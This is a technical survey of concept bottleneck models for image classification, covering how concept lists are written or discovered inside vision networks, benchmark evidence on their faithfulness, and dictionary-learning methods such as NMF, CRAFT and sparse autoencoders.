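# Concept bottleneck models built from a vision model's own features

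## What a concept bottleneck is and where its concepts can come from

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first scores its input on a set of concepts that people have words for, such as "forked tail" or "white throat", and then computes the class from those scores alone. An ordinary image classifier gets from pixels to a class through intermediate numbers that have no names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name. Researchers have since built CBMs for text, tables and video, but more than 80% of the papers surveyed in *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) deal only with images.

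Experts or a language model usually write the list of concepts beforehand. Some newer methods instead take the concepts from inside a trained vision network, on the theory that a network able to tell 200 bird species apart must have learned visual distinctions that help it do so.

### One photograph through the model

Take a photograph of a barn swallow. The image x enters a backbone φ, a trained network whose weights usually stay fixed from here on. The backbone turns the pixels into a feature vector a = φ(x), which is a list of numbers: 512 of them for ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network. A second function g, made up of one concept detector per concept, turns the features into concept scores c = g(a). The last layer then computes the class scores as

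Wc + b

where W holds one weight for every pair of class and concept, and b holds one constant per class. The highest class score wins.

Suppose there are three concepts and two classes, barn swallow and tree swallow. Both birds have blue backs. The barn swallow has a deeply forked tail, the tree swallow a white throat. The bird in the photograph has folded its tail, so the detector for "forked tail" gives a score of only 0.2. With invented weights, the sum looks like this:

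| Concept | Score | Weight, barn swallow | Contribution | Weight, tree swallow | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue back | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| forked tail | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.2 |
| white throat | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| constant b | | | 0 | | 0.5 |
| class score | | | 1.3 | | 1.4 |

The model wrongly outputs "tree swallow" by a small margin. Each concept contributes its score times its weight, so the cause is easy to find. The blue back adds the same amount to both classes, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The error comes from the missed forked tail, which would have given the barn swallow most of its total. Someone who can see the fork in the photograph can set that concept's score to 1, which brings the barn swallow's total to 3.7 and the tree swallow's to 0.6.

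Real models are larger. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) used 278 concepts to classify 200 bird species, which requires 55,600 weights, too many to read. Like many CBM builders, they therefore trained the last layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The result is called a sparse linear classifier. When one of their concept scores is below zero, the explanation lists that concept as absent.

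### Feature vectors, directions and CLIP

An image with two features can be pictured as a point on a sheet of paper. An image with 512 features is a point in a 512-dimensional space, where the same arithmetic applies. A direction in that space is an arrow, written as another list of 512 numbers. To measure how far an image lies along the arrow, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. For an image at (2, 1) and an arrow (0.8, 0.6), this gives 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. If striped things lie far along an arrow and other things do not, the arrow works as a stripe detector. In the simplest CBMs, g is a stack of such arrows.

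Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, showed how to find a direction in a network's feature space for a chosen concept. To find the direction for stripes, one runs photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of feature vectors. The concept's direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. To test whether stripes matter for recognizing zebras, Kim and colleagues computed the share of zebra photographs whose zebra score would rise if their feature vectors moved slightly in that direction.

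The procedure returns a direction for any set of pictures, whether or not the set is meaningful, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results. Even a stable direction can capture more than its label suggests. For example, when they sorted pictures of stripes along a direction learned from photographs of CEOs, pinstripes ranked highest.

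CLIP, the vision-language model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), made it possible to get a direction from words alone. It has two networks, one for images and one for texts, that output vectors in a shared space. Its training data was 400 million images paired with texts from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the cosine similarity (which is 1 when two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N mismatched ones.

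After training, CLIP can represent the phrase "a bird with a forked tail" as a vector. The similarity between that vector and a photograph's vector gives a rough score for the concept, so nobody has to label tails. With class names as the texts, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. However, CBMs need to score details such as the shape of a tail, which is harder than naming the main object in a picture.

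### What the design promises

The swallow example shows the three things people want from a CBM, which Knab and colleagues call explanation, intervention and debugging. The contributions give a reason for the prediction that a person can read. A person can also correct a mistake by changing the scores, without retraining the model. And because the class depends only on the concept scores, an engineer can check what the model relies on and tell whether an error comes from a faulty detector or a faulty weight.

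Koh and colleagues tested corrections on knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset's labels, so the test simulates a radiologist who always agrees with those labels.

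They also tested how well the models work when a shortcut available in training is removed. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The black-box model, a classifier without a bottleneck, got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, while the best CBMs got 48.2% wrong, still more than double their error on ordinary bird photographs. Errors in the concept scores also roughly doubled, from about 3% to 7%, presumably because the concept detectors had learned to rely partly on the background.

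The usual alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and explain its output afterwards. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each pixel by how much it matters to the class score. It can highlight a bird's head without showing whether the colour, the beak or the eye mattered. Kim and colleagues add that each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know how much ears matter for cats in general has to look through the maps one by one.

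Saliency maps may not reflect the model at all. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes earlier experiments in which some methods produced maps that hardly depended on the network's parameters, and others in which several methods ranked pixels little better than chance. It also warns that tests of this kind, which delete pixels and measure how the output changes, are sensitive to what replaces the deleted pixels. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, think the more basic problem is that researchers have never agreed on which question a saliency map should be used to answer.

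One can also look for concepts in a black-box model that has already been trained. When Koh and colleagues did this with linear detectors on bird images, the error per concept was about 9%, compared with 3% for concept bottleneck models trained on the concepts from the start. Detectors added after training also give no clean way to change one concept and see how the predicted class changes.

A CBM's last layer is readable, but its concept detectors sit on a backbone as opaque as any other. The promised benefits of a CBM hold only if each score measures the concept it is named after. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found CBMs with high concept accuracy whose scores relied on the wrong parts of the image.

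A related failure is leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the class beyond what the concepts mean. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained detectors for "is a 4" and "is a 5" on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network given only those two scores could still tell odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

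### History: the 2020 model and what followed

In 2009, before concept bottlenecks had that name, Kumar and colleagues used human-specified attributes to recognise faces, and Lampert and colleagues used them to recognise animals. Neural networks trained to predict classes directly from pixels soon outperformed both. Koh and colleagues revived the approach by giving one layer of a modern network one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept.

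"Concept Bottleneck Models" compares three ways of training. In the independent version, the detectors learn from images with concept labels, the class layer learns to predict the class from the true concept labels, and the two are combined only at test time. In the sequential version, the detectors are trained first and the class layer learns from their predictions. The joint version trains both at once to minimize the class error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets the weight of the concept error.

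On CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24%, the joint model 19.9% and the black box 17.5%. The joint model was more accurate than the other two bottleneck models, but with a small λ its concept units match their labels less well. In one such model for the knee X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predictions slightly worse. The independent model improved most when all the concepts were corrected, because its class layer had learned from true values. Methods that keep the backbone frozen, including that of De Santis and colleagues, generally train in sequence.

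Much later work relies on the bird concepts, but their labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. One crowdworker had labelled each CUB photograph for 312 attributes. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, kept 112 attributes, and gave every bird of a species the same labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels match the original per-photograph ones in only about 82% of cases. A network that recognises the species can match every concept label without using the beak or the tail, so the 3% concept error from 2020 is weak evidence that the detectors respond to the parts they are named after.

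The need for such labels was the main obstacle to wider use, and later work removed it. In 2023 Yuksekgonul and colleagues built concept layers from the kind of directions Kim and colleagues had described, or from text when the backbone was CLIP. Others had language models write the concept list. In 2024 Rao and colleagues took the concepts themselves from CLIP's features. The survey by Knab and colleagues includes 2 papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

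### Three answers to where concepts should come from

Koh and colleagues wanted concepts fixed in advance, and some tasks seem to require this. Doctors grade arthritis of the knee by bone spurs and narrowed joint space, so a model that used other concepts would base its grade on features outside the grade's definition. A radiologist can also correct a concept's score only if she knows how to look for that concept.

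Written lists of concepts often leave out ones the model needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". Espinosa Zarlenga calls a list complete if, once the concepts C are known, the image X adds almost no information about the class Y, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where I is mutual information. Few real lists come close, and he argues that some leakage is then useful. Lists from language models can also contain concepts that no image could show, such as "warm to the touch", which De Santis and colleagues found in a list for skin lesions.

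In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) object that any predefined list of concepts assumes the backbone encodes them, which nobody can know beforehand. They use an algorithm to find a set of directions from which the backbone's feature vectors can be approximately rebuilt, take an image's similarity to each direction as its concept scores, and fit a sparse linear classifier to those scores. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) also selects a small set of concepts from a frozen backbone, and reports accuracy equal to or above that of the model it learns from.

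Discovered concepts have the advantage of being present in the network by construction. But a direction that helps reconstruct feature vectors may not match anything a person would name, in which case people cannot interpret the bottleneck even though it is small.

De Santis and colleagues also start from discovered features but do not use them as the bottleneck. A multimodal language model, which can read images as well as text, proposes a name for each feature by comparing pictures that activate it strongly with pictures that do not. They call this name "only a hypothesis" about what the feature responds to, so they have the same model label the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images and train a new detector on those labels. Anyone can then check the detector's scores against labelled pictures.

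They give up the direct link to the original network. The new detector may respond to something other than the feature that suggested it, and the accuracy of its labels depends on how well the language model recognizes visual details such as the texture of a mole. The method is also still less accurate than black-box models, which "still outperform ours", De Santis said in MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*.

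Some of this disagreement is about purpose. An engineer auditing a classifier already in use wants the features that classifier computes, whatever they turn out to be. A clinic choosing a new classifier may not care how faithfully it copies an older network, as long as the concept labeled "bone spur" actually detects bone spurs.

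## The case for writing the concept list in advance

Koh and colleagues built a CBM on the signs that radiologists already use to grade arthritic knees, so a radiologist can check the model's reasons against the X-ray without first studying what a network's internal features respond to.

A good list also does some of the work that training images would otherwise have to do. On the knee X-rays, a CBM trained on about a quarter of the images did as well as a black-box model trained on all of them, though on bird photographs there was little or no saving. To see when to expect a saving, Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case, linear regression with many training examples. They compared the two models' excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best possible model. The CBM's excess error divided by the black-box model's is at most

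((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of input values, σ_C² the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the quantity to predict. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and concepts a tenth as noisy as the target, the bound is 0.11/1.1, so the CBM has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the concepts are as noisy as the target, the bound rises to about a half.

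Whoever writes the list can also require a concept. If a hospital wants every grade to take bone spurs into account, it can put them on the list and pay for the labels, whereas a search through a trained network's features might not find them. On the knee X-rays, as on the birds, Koh and colleagues recovered the concepts less accurately from an already trained black-box model than the CBMs predicted them. The typical error on the X-rays was 0.68 for the black-box model and 0.53 for the CBMs.

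Finally, a written concept has a meaning before anyone builds its detector, so people can label images for it and count the detector's mistakes. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds that expert lists are short enough to make errors easy to trace, and that experts choose concepts visible in the image.

### From a list to a set of detectors

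Koh and colleagues needed a label for every concept on every training image. Three later methods need far fewer labels from people, or none.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) start from a trained network and learn one direction per concept from 50 pairs of pictures, each pair having one picture with the concept and one without. The pictures can come from a different dataset. If a is an image's feature vector and v is the concept's direction, the image's score for that concept is (a · v)/‖v‖², the projection of a onto v measured in lengths of v. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the class from the scores. On the bird photographs, an ordinary CBM needed about 20 times as many concept annotations to reach similar accuracy.

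"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" used phrases instead of pictures to define concepts when the backbone was CLIP. It took the phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, such as that a cat has whiskers.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-3 write the list. For each class, they asked it for the features most important for recognising the class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then deleted phrases that were too long, too similar to a class name ("a cat" doesn't explain why a picture shows a cat) or too similar to another phrase, along with any that CLIP did not match strongly to the training images.

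CLIP then replaces the human labeller. It scores every training image against every remaining phrase, and for each phrase Oikarinen and colleagues train a linear detector on the backbone's features to reproduce the pattern of scores. They standardise and cube both CLIP's scores and the detector's, then maximise the cosine similarity between them. Cubing makes an image three standard deviations above the average count 27 times as much as an image one deviation above it, so the detector has to match CLIP mainly on the clearest examples. They discard detectors whose similarity stays below 0.45 on held-out images.

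The backbone can be any network, since CLIP only supplies the targets. With 4,505 concepts and 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, the method reached 72.0% on ImageNet, against 76.1% for the original network. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowdworkers the ten images that scored highest on each concept. The workers agreed that the name fitted in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for the backbone's own units, which were named automatically. This favours writing the names first, although the ten highest-scoring images are weak evidence of the detector's errors on the rest.

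CLIP can match a phrase to a picture without showing where the match is. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore takes its labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around whatever fits a given phrase. For each training photograph, Srivastava and colleagues queried Grounding DINO with the concepts that a language model had listed for the photograph's class. A concept with a sufficiently confident box got the label 1, and every other concept got 0. They removed concepts that never got a box. They also cropped photographs to single boxes, as extra examples of one concept each, before training the concept detectors and a sparse linear classifier. When each class could use only five concepts on average, their model was at least 4.27 percentage points more accurate than earlier CBMs.

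These labels can be wrong because Grounding DINO is queried only for the concepts on each class's list. If "blue back" is on the tree swallow's list but not the barn swallow's, Grounding DINO never receives the phrase for a barn swallow photograph, and the label is 0 however blue the bird is. The "blue back" detector therefore learns in part to tell the two species apart. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps this labeling step but uses a newer object detector. It also replaces the final classifier with a second bottleneck that turns the class name into concept scores, and gains another 2.5 points on average over four datasets.

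### Missing concepts and invisible ones

The main objection to all these methods is that a person or language model writes the list before anyone knows what the task requires or what the network can detect. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues got 52% accuracy from a concept bottleneck model with a general-purpose list of 170 concepts, while the original model got 70%. A list of 527 phrases from ConceptNet raised the bottleneck model's accuracy to 60%.

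To compensate for a short concept list, the researchers use a second linear classifier that works directly from the backbone's features and adds its output to the class scores. This hybrid reached 68 to 69%, but part of every class score now bypasses the concepts. To test the effect of this bypass, they trained models on classes that appeared with a misleading object, such as tables always pictured with a dog, and tested them on images without that object. They then set the weight from the misleading concept to the class, such as from "dog" to "table", to zero and scaled up the remaining weights. Over ten such cases, this raised accuracy by an average of 9 points in the pure CBM and 6 in the hybrid, whose second classifier could still use the misleading object.

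When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3's concept list with one from ConceptNet, accuracy on the 200 bird species fell from 74.3% to 2.2%, because ConceptNet had no concepts for names such as "Groove billed Ani". Other lists include things that no photograph shows, such as "loud music" and "location", which Srivastava and colleagues found among the concepts of Label-free CBMs.

Automatic filters remove some of these phrases, but they also remove good ones. In a worked example on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include horses, deer and cars, the filter meant to remove concepts absent from the images deleted "legs" and "long legs" because their CLIP scores were too low. A later filter deleted "a wheel" but kept "four wheels". So a written list guarantees coverage only if someone checks what the filters removed.

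Schrodi and colleagues' objection also applies. If a frozen backbone never learned to separate two beak shapes, listing both will not produce a linear detector for either. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by training the whole network on the concept labels.

### What CBM-Bench found with human labels

Alshami and colleagues tested six kinds of CBM using concept labels made by people, which removes the errors of CLIP and object detectors. Three are "hard", meaning they pass only a 0 or a 1 for each concept to the last layer. The other three are "soft" and pass graded scores or, in one case, a short vector per concept. The tests used CUB, a dataset of birds, as well as PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, in which people have outlined the parts of animals, vehicles and other objects.

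| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Hard CBMs | Soft CBMs | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 40 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 20 | 89 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On CUB, the bottleneck barely reduces accuracy. On PartImageNet, the hard models predict 98% of the concepts correctly but fail at the task, because the list has only four concepts for four-legged animals (head, body, foot and tail). These allow at most 16 combinations of present and absent, and the combination depends more on which parts are in the frame than on the species. A classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12% accuracy.

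The soft models' 71 to 75% accuracy therefore can't come from the presence or absence of the parts. The graded scores must leak other information, so this accuracy isn't evidence that 40 concepts are enough. Soft models hide the weakness of the concept list, which shows up as low accuracy in a hard model. Alshami and colleagues also found that each score in a hard model corresponds more exclusively to its labelled concept, which makes it safer to correct scores by hand.

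Hard models do worse than soft ones even when the concept list is long. On Pascal-Part, which has more than four concepts per class, they trail by at least 10 points.

Alshami and colleagues then examined where in the image the evidence for each concept lies. They computed a heat map for each concept score and measured the share of the map's positive weight that fell inside the region people had outlined. With Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, the average share was 26 to 40% on CUB, 11 to 17% on PartImageNet and 6 to 7% on Pascal-Part. According to the benchmark's statistics, the average part covers about 7% of the picture in PartImageNet and 5% in Pascal-Part, so a map spread evenly over a Pascal-Part photograph would score nearly as well as the models did.

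Different heat-map methods also rank models differently. On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM's ranking of the six models correlates negatively with another method's. But all three methods that Alshami and colleagues tried gave low scores on the two part datasets.

A separate test, SUB, uses synthetic bird pictures instead of heat maps. In each picture, one attribute of a species is replaced with another, such as a barn swallow given a red back. CBMs trained on CUB detected the new attribute in only 28 to 34% of the pictures, which Alshami and colleagues describe as below random chance. The models correctly scored the old attribute as absent in 50 to 61%. They seem to recognise the species and output the attributes that usually go with it.

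### How far better lists and labels help

A defender of written lists can blame each of these failures on a particular list or training method. A list written to separate 158 classes would include more than 40 body parts. The models that failed on swapped attributes were trained on CUB labels, which are the same for every image of a species. Other datasets label each image separately. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels.

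Much of the evidence supports this reply. The collapse to 2.2% on birds came from using ConceptNet's list, and switching to GPT-3's list reversed it. Training also matters. On Pascal-Part, two versions of the same hard model, with the same list and the same 96% concept accuracy, classified 52% and 70% of the images correctly. When Alshami and colleagues gave the concept labels more weight in training, the soft models' scores on PartImageNet leaked less.

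A few human labels can help make CLIP's concept scores more accurate. Selvaraj and colleagues compared CLIP's scores for the 312 CUB attributes with the dataset's labels and found a concept accuracy of only 24% on their measure, even though a classifier built on those scores identified the right species 76% of the time. CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also describes CLIP's concept labels as noisy and often incomplete. Selvaraj and colleagues then added a small trainable layer, labelled a few examples per class, and trained the model to give similar concept scores to images of the same class. Concept accuracy rose to 64% and species accuracy to 81%, slightly above their black-box model's 79%.

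The reply works less well for spatial grounding. In PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, the concept labels differ from photograph to photograph, so species-wide labels cannot explain why the evidence still fell mostly outside the outlined parts. A detector for "quadruped head" can be right almost every time by recognising a dog from its fur, because most photographs of dogs include the head. Training on labels that mark a concept only as present or absent does not favour using the head itself.

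Boxes might supply that reason. In *AI Framework Makes Machine Learning Models Safer and Easier to Understand*, Bruch quotes Lily Weng, who led the VLG-CBM project, as saying that the model "ensures that its reasoning matches what a human would actually see". This claim is too strong because the boxes determine the labels and the cropped training pictures, but nothing forces the finished detector to use the pixels inside them. CBM-Bench also did not include VLG-CBM.

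Automation also weakens the original argument for lists. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the ImageNet concept list a second time, accuracy stayed within a tenth of a point, but the concepts used to explain the same photograph could differ considerably. A vocabulary that changes between runs does not belong to the user the way a radiologist's does. For medical images, where the expert's vocabulary matters most, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend methods that learn from human concept labels, because CLIP is weaker there. Those methods require the expensive labelling that the newer ones were meant to avoid.

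Even a long list can omit concepts the model needs. Oikarinen and colleagues found that for some of their ImageNet model's mistakes, none of the 4,505 concepts separated the right class from the wrong one. In one case, the model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider. Two snake species may differ only in a fine pattern that is hard to describe. The researchers write that new concepts could often fix such errors, but someone first has to notice the pattern and name it.

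## How concepts are found inside a trained network

The first place to look for a network's own concepts is its individual neurons. ResNet-18 turns each photograph into 512 numbers, one per neuron. If one of those neurons responded only to forked tails, it would already be a concept detector. Some neurons in vision models do match a single visual property, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to circles, squares, pink and red. If a CBM used that neuron as a concept, nobody could tell which of the four had raised a class score.

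### More properties than neurons

Elhage and colleagues explain such neurons with the hypothesis of superposition, that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property gets its own direction in feature space, and the directions overlap a little. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

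Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, an image with the first property at full strength also seems to have the second at a tenth of full strength. This does little harm when most properties are absent from most images, because few of them interfere at any one time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference.

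To observe superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five properties into two numbers and then rebuild all five. When the properties were usually present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

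A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that perpendicular concept directions also produce polysemantic neurons if they don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). The directions are perpendicular, but both neurons respond to both concepts.

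For building a CBM, the fact that concepts don't line up with single neurons may matter more than the fact that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. De Santis and colleagues searched for bird concepts with a dictionary of 512 directions in a 512-dimensional space, and for skin-lesion concepts with 512 directions in a 2,048-dimensional space. Neither dictionary could hold more concepts than the backbone has neurons. Their method needs only the weaker assumption that concepts correspond to directions and that each image contains few of them.

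### One problem with four sets of constraints

Put the feature vectors of N images into a table A, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Dictionary learning looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ UC

Each row of C is a concept vector, a direction in feature space. Each row of U lists how much of each concept one image contains. The usual goal is to minimize the squared error ‖A − UC‖².

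*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that several older, seemingly different methods for discovering concepts all solve this problem and differ only in the constraints they place on U and C.

| Method | Amounts in U | Concept vectors in C |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | a single 1 per image, the rest 0 | unrestricted |
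| Principal component analysis (PCA) | unrestricted | at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | zero or positive | zero or positive entries |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | computed from A by a small network, few nonzero per image | unrestricted |

A small invented example shows how much the constraints matter. Three photographs pass through a backbone with three neurons:

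| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forked tail only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| white throat only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neuron 2 is polysemantic because it responds to both tails and throats. With two concepts, NMF finds the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), up to a change of scale. The amounts of the two concepts are (1, 0) for the first photograph, (0, 1) for the second and (1, 1) for the third, because (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). The reconstruction is perfect, and each concept corresponds to one visible mark.

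PCA without subtracting the average also reconstructs the table perfectly, but its vectors point along (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The first photograph is their sum, the second is their difference, and the third is twice the first vector. So one "concept" responds to either mark, and the other is positive for a forked tail and negative for a white throat. K-means cannot describe the third photograph as a combination. It must put two of the three photographs in one cluster, which leaves a squared error of at least 2.5.

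NMF separates the two marks because each also appears without the other. If every photograph showed both marks equally strongly, every row would be a multiple of (2, 2, 2), and a single merged concept would fit perfectly. No method based only on reconstruction error could then detect that there were two marks.

Fel and colleagues compared the three older methods on real features from ten ImageNet classes. For ResNet-50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 with PCA, 0.57 with NMF and 0.66 with k-means. None of the amounts were zero with PCA, compared with 44% with NMF and 95% with k-means, so a PCA explanation involves every concept and a k-means explanation only one. PCA's vectors also changed most between subsets of the images. In its usual form, PCA finds directions along which the features vary, so it can miss a dog's head if every picture of the class has one. NMF was almost as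 accurate as PCA, and its amounts are never negative, so concepts can only be added together, which suits objects made of parts.

### CRAFT: crops, then factorisation

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) turned NMF into a complete procedure called *CRAFT*. To explain how a network recognises chain saws, they collect the images the network classifies as chain saws, rightly or wrongly, because they want to explain the network rather than the dataset's labels. They then cut the images into crops and resize each crop to the network's input size. An earlier method, ACE, cut out segments and filled the rest of the frame with a constant value, which could itself affect the features. Crops are safer because modern networks are often trained on cropped images.

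The network turns each crop into a feature vector, which becomes one row of A. The entries must be zero or positive, which many networks guarantee with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. NMF then finds U and C, and a person can look at the crops with the largest amount of each concept to see what it stands for. For chain saws, the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The last four are not parts of the saw, so a list of chain-saw parts would have left them out.

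For a new image, the procedure keeps C fixed and finds the non-negative amounts that best rebuild the image's feature vector, a standard problem called non-negative least squares. In one case, a ResNet-50 had labelled an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter typical of people clearing snow.

When a concept looks jumbled, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops where it is strongest and rerun the factorisation on those crops' features from an earlier layer, which can split the concept into clearer sub-concepts.

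Schrodi, Schur and colleagues chose CRAFT for their CBM in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025), the later version of their 2024 paper, because earlier work had found that people could understand its concepts. CRAFT may suit some backbones better than others. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet, they had to let the model use more concepts per image to keep its accuracy. They suspect that NMF is a poor match for a transformer's features.

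### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy feature vectors through a hidden layer in which few units are active at once. It needs no labels. De Santis and colleagues use a common form with two steps. For a feature vector a, the encoder computes

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

It subtracts a constant vector b_D, multiplies the result by each hidden unit's weights and adds a constant for that unit. The ReLU switches a unit off whenever the sum is negative. The decoder then rebuilds the features:

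â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

Each hidden unit's row in W_D is its concept vector. The decoder sums the concept vectors, weighted by the activations in h. Apart from the constant b_D, then, h is the image's row of U, and W_D is C.

Training minimises the average over all images of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by λ, so each active unit increases the loss. The SAE can use any number of units when λ is zero, but a very large λ switches them all off.

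The ReLU in the encoder lets an SAE separate overlapping concepts. Two properties can share a single number, with one raising it and the other lowering it. Shi and colleagues report that as both properties become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each property's variance unexplained. The encoder also scores a new image in one pass, whereas CRAFT has to solve a small optimisation problem.

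However, the penalty distorts the scores. For the photograph with only a forked tail, with the concept vector fixed at (2, 1, 0) and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at an activation of 0.9 instead of 1, because going from 0.9 to 1 would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists this shrinkage as a drawback of the penalty. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, but it gives a plain image as many concepts as a crowded one.

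*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's features for a large collection of web images, without reference to any classification task, and then reused its concepts for four tasks. The researchers preferred an SAE to PCA because an SAE can have more concepts than the backbone has neurons. They also warn that sparsity does not guarantee that a unit will make sense to a person.

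### Matryoshka SAEs and the trouble with large dictionaries

A larger dictionary reconstructs features better, but it also gives the SAE more ways to use fewer active units. In the bird example, an SAE with a third unit pointing along (2, 2, 2) could represent the third photograph with one active unit instead of two. If all concept vectors have length 1, this cuts the penalty from about 4.5λ to 3.5λ with no loss in reconstruction. The training objective therefore rewards a merged concept, "forked tail and white throat", even though the two marks are separate.

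Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this feature composition and describe two related problems. In feature splitting, several specific concepts replace a general one. In feature absorption, the general concept remains but no longer covers some of its cases. They found an example of absorption in a small language model trained on children's stories. With a dictionary of 300 units, one unit responded to female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000 units, a separate "Lily" unit appeared and the general unit stopped responding to that name. They also cite an experiment in which doubling a dictionary's size produced a larger dictionary where only a third of the units represented anything new.

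Their remedy takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE has its units in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the features several times, using only the first m₁ units, then the first m₂, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Its loss adds up all these errors:

Σ ‖a − â_m‖², summed over m = m₁, m₂, …

Here â_m is the reconstruction from the first m units. The loss also includes an auxiliary term, and a variant of TopK can keep the activations sparse.

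Suppose the sizes are 10, 100 and 1,000. The first ten units affect all three reconstruction errors, and the smallest reconstruction uses only those ten, which favours broad concepts such as "striped". A later unit for "striped breast" can't replace the "striped" unit on striped breasts, because the smallest reconstruction doesn't include it. If the "striped" unit stopped responding to them, the error of that reconstruction would rise.

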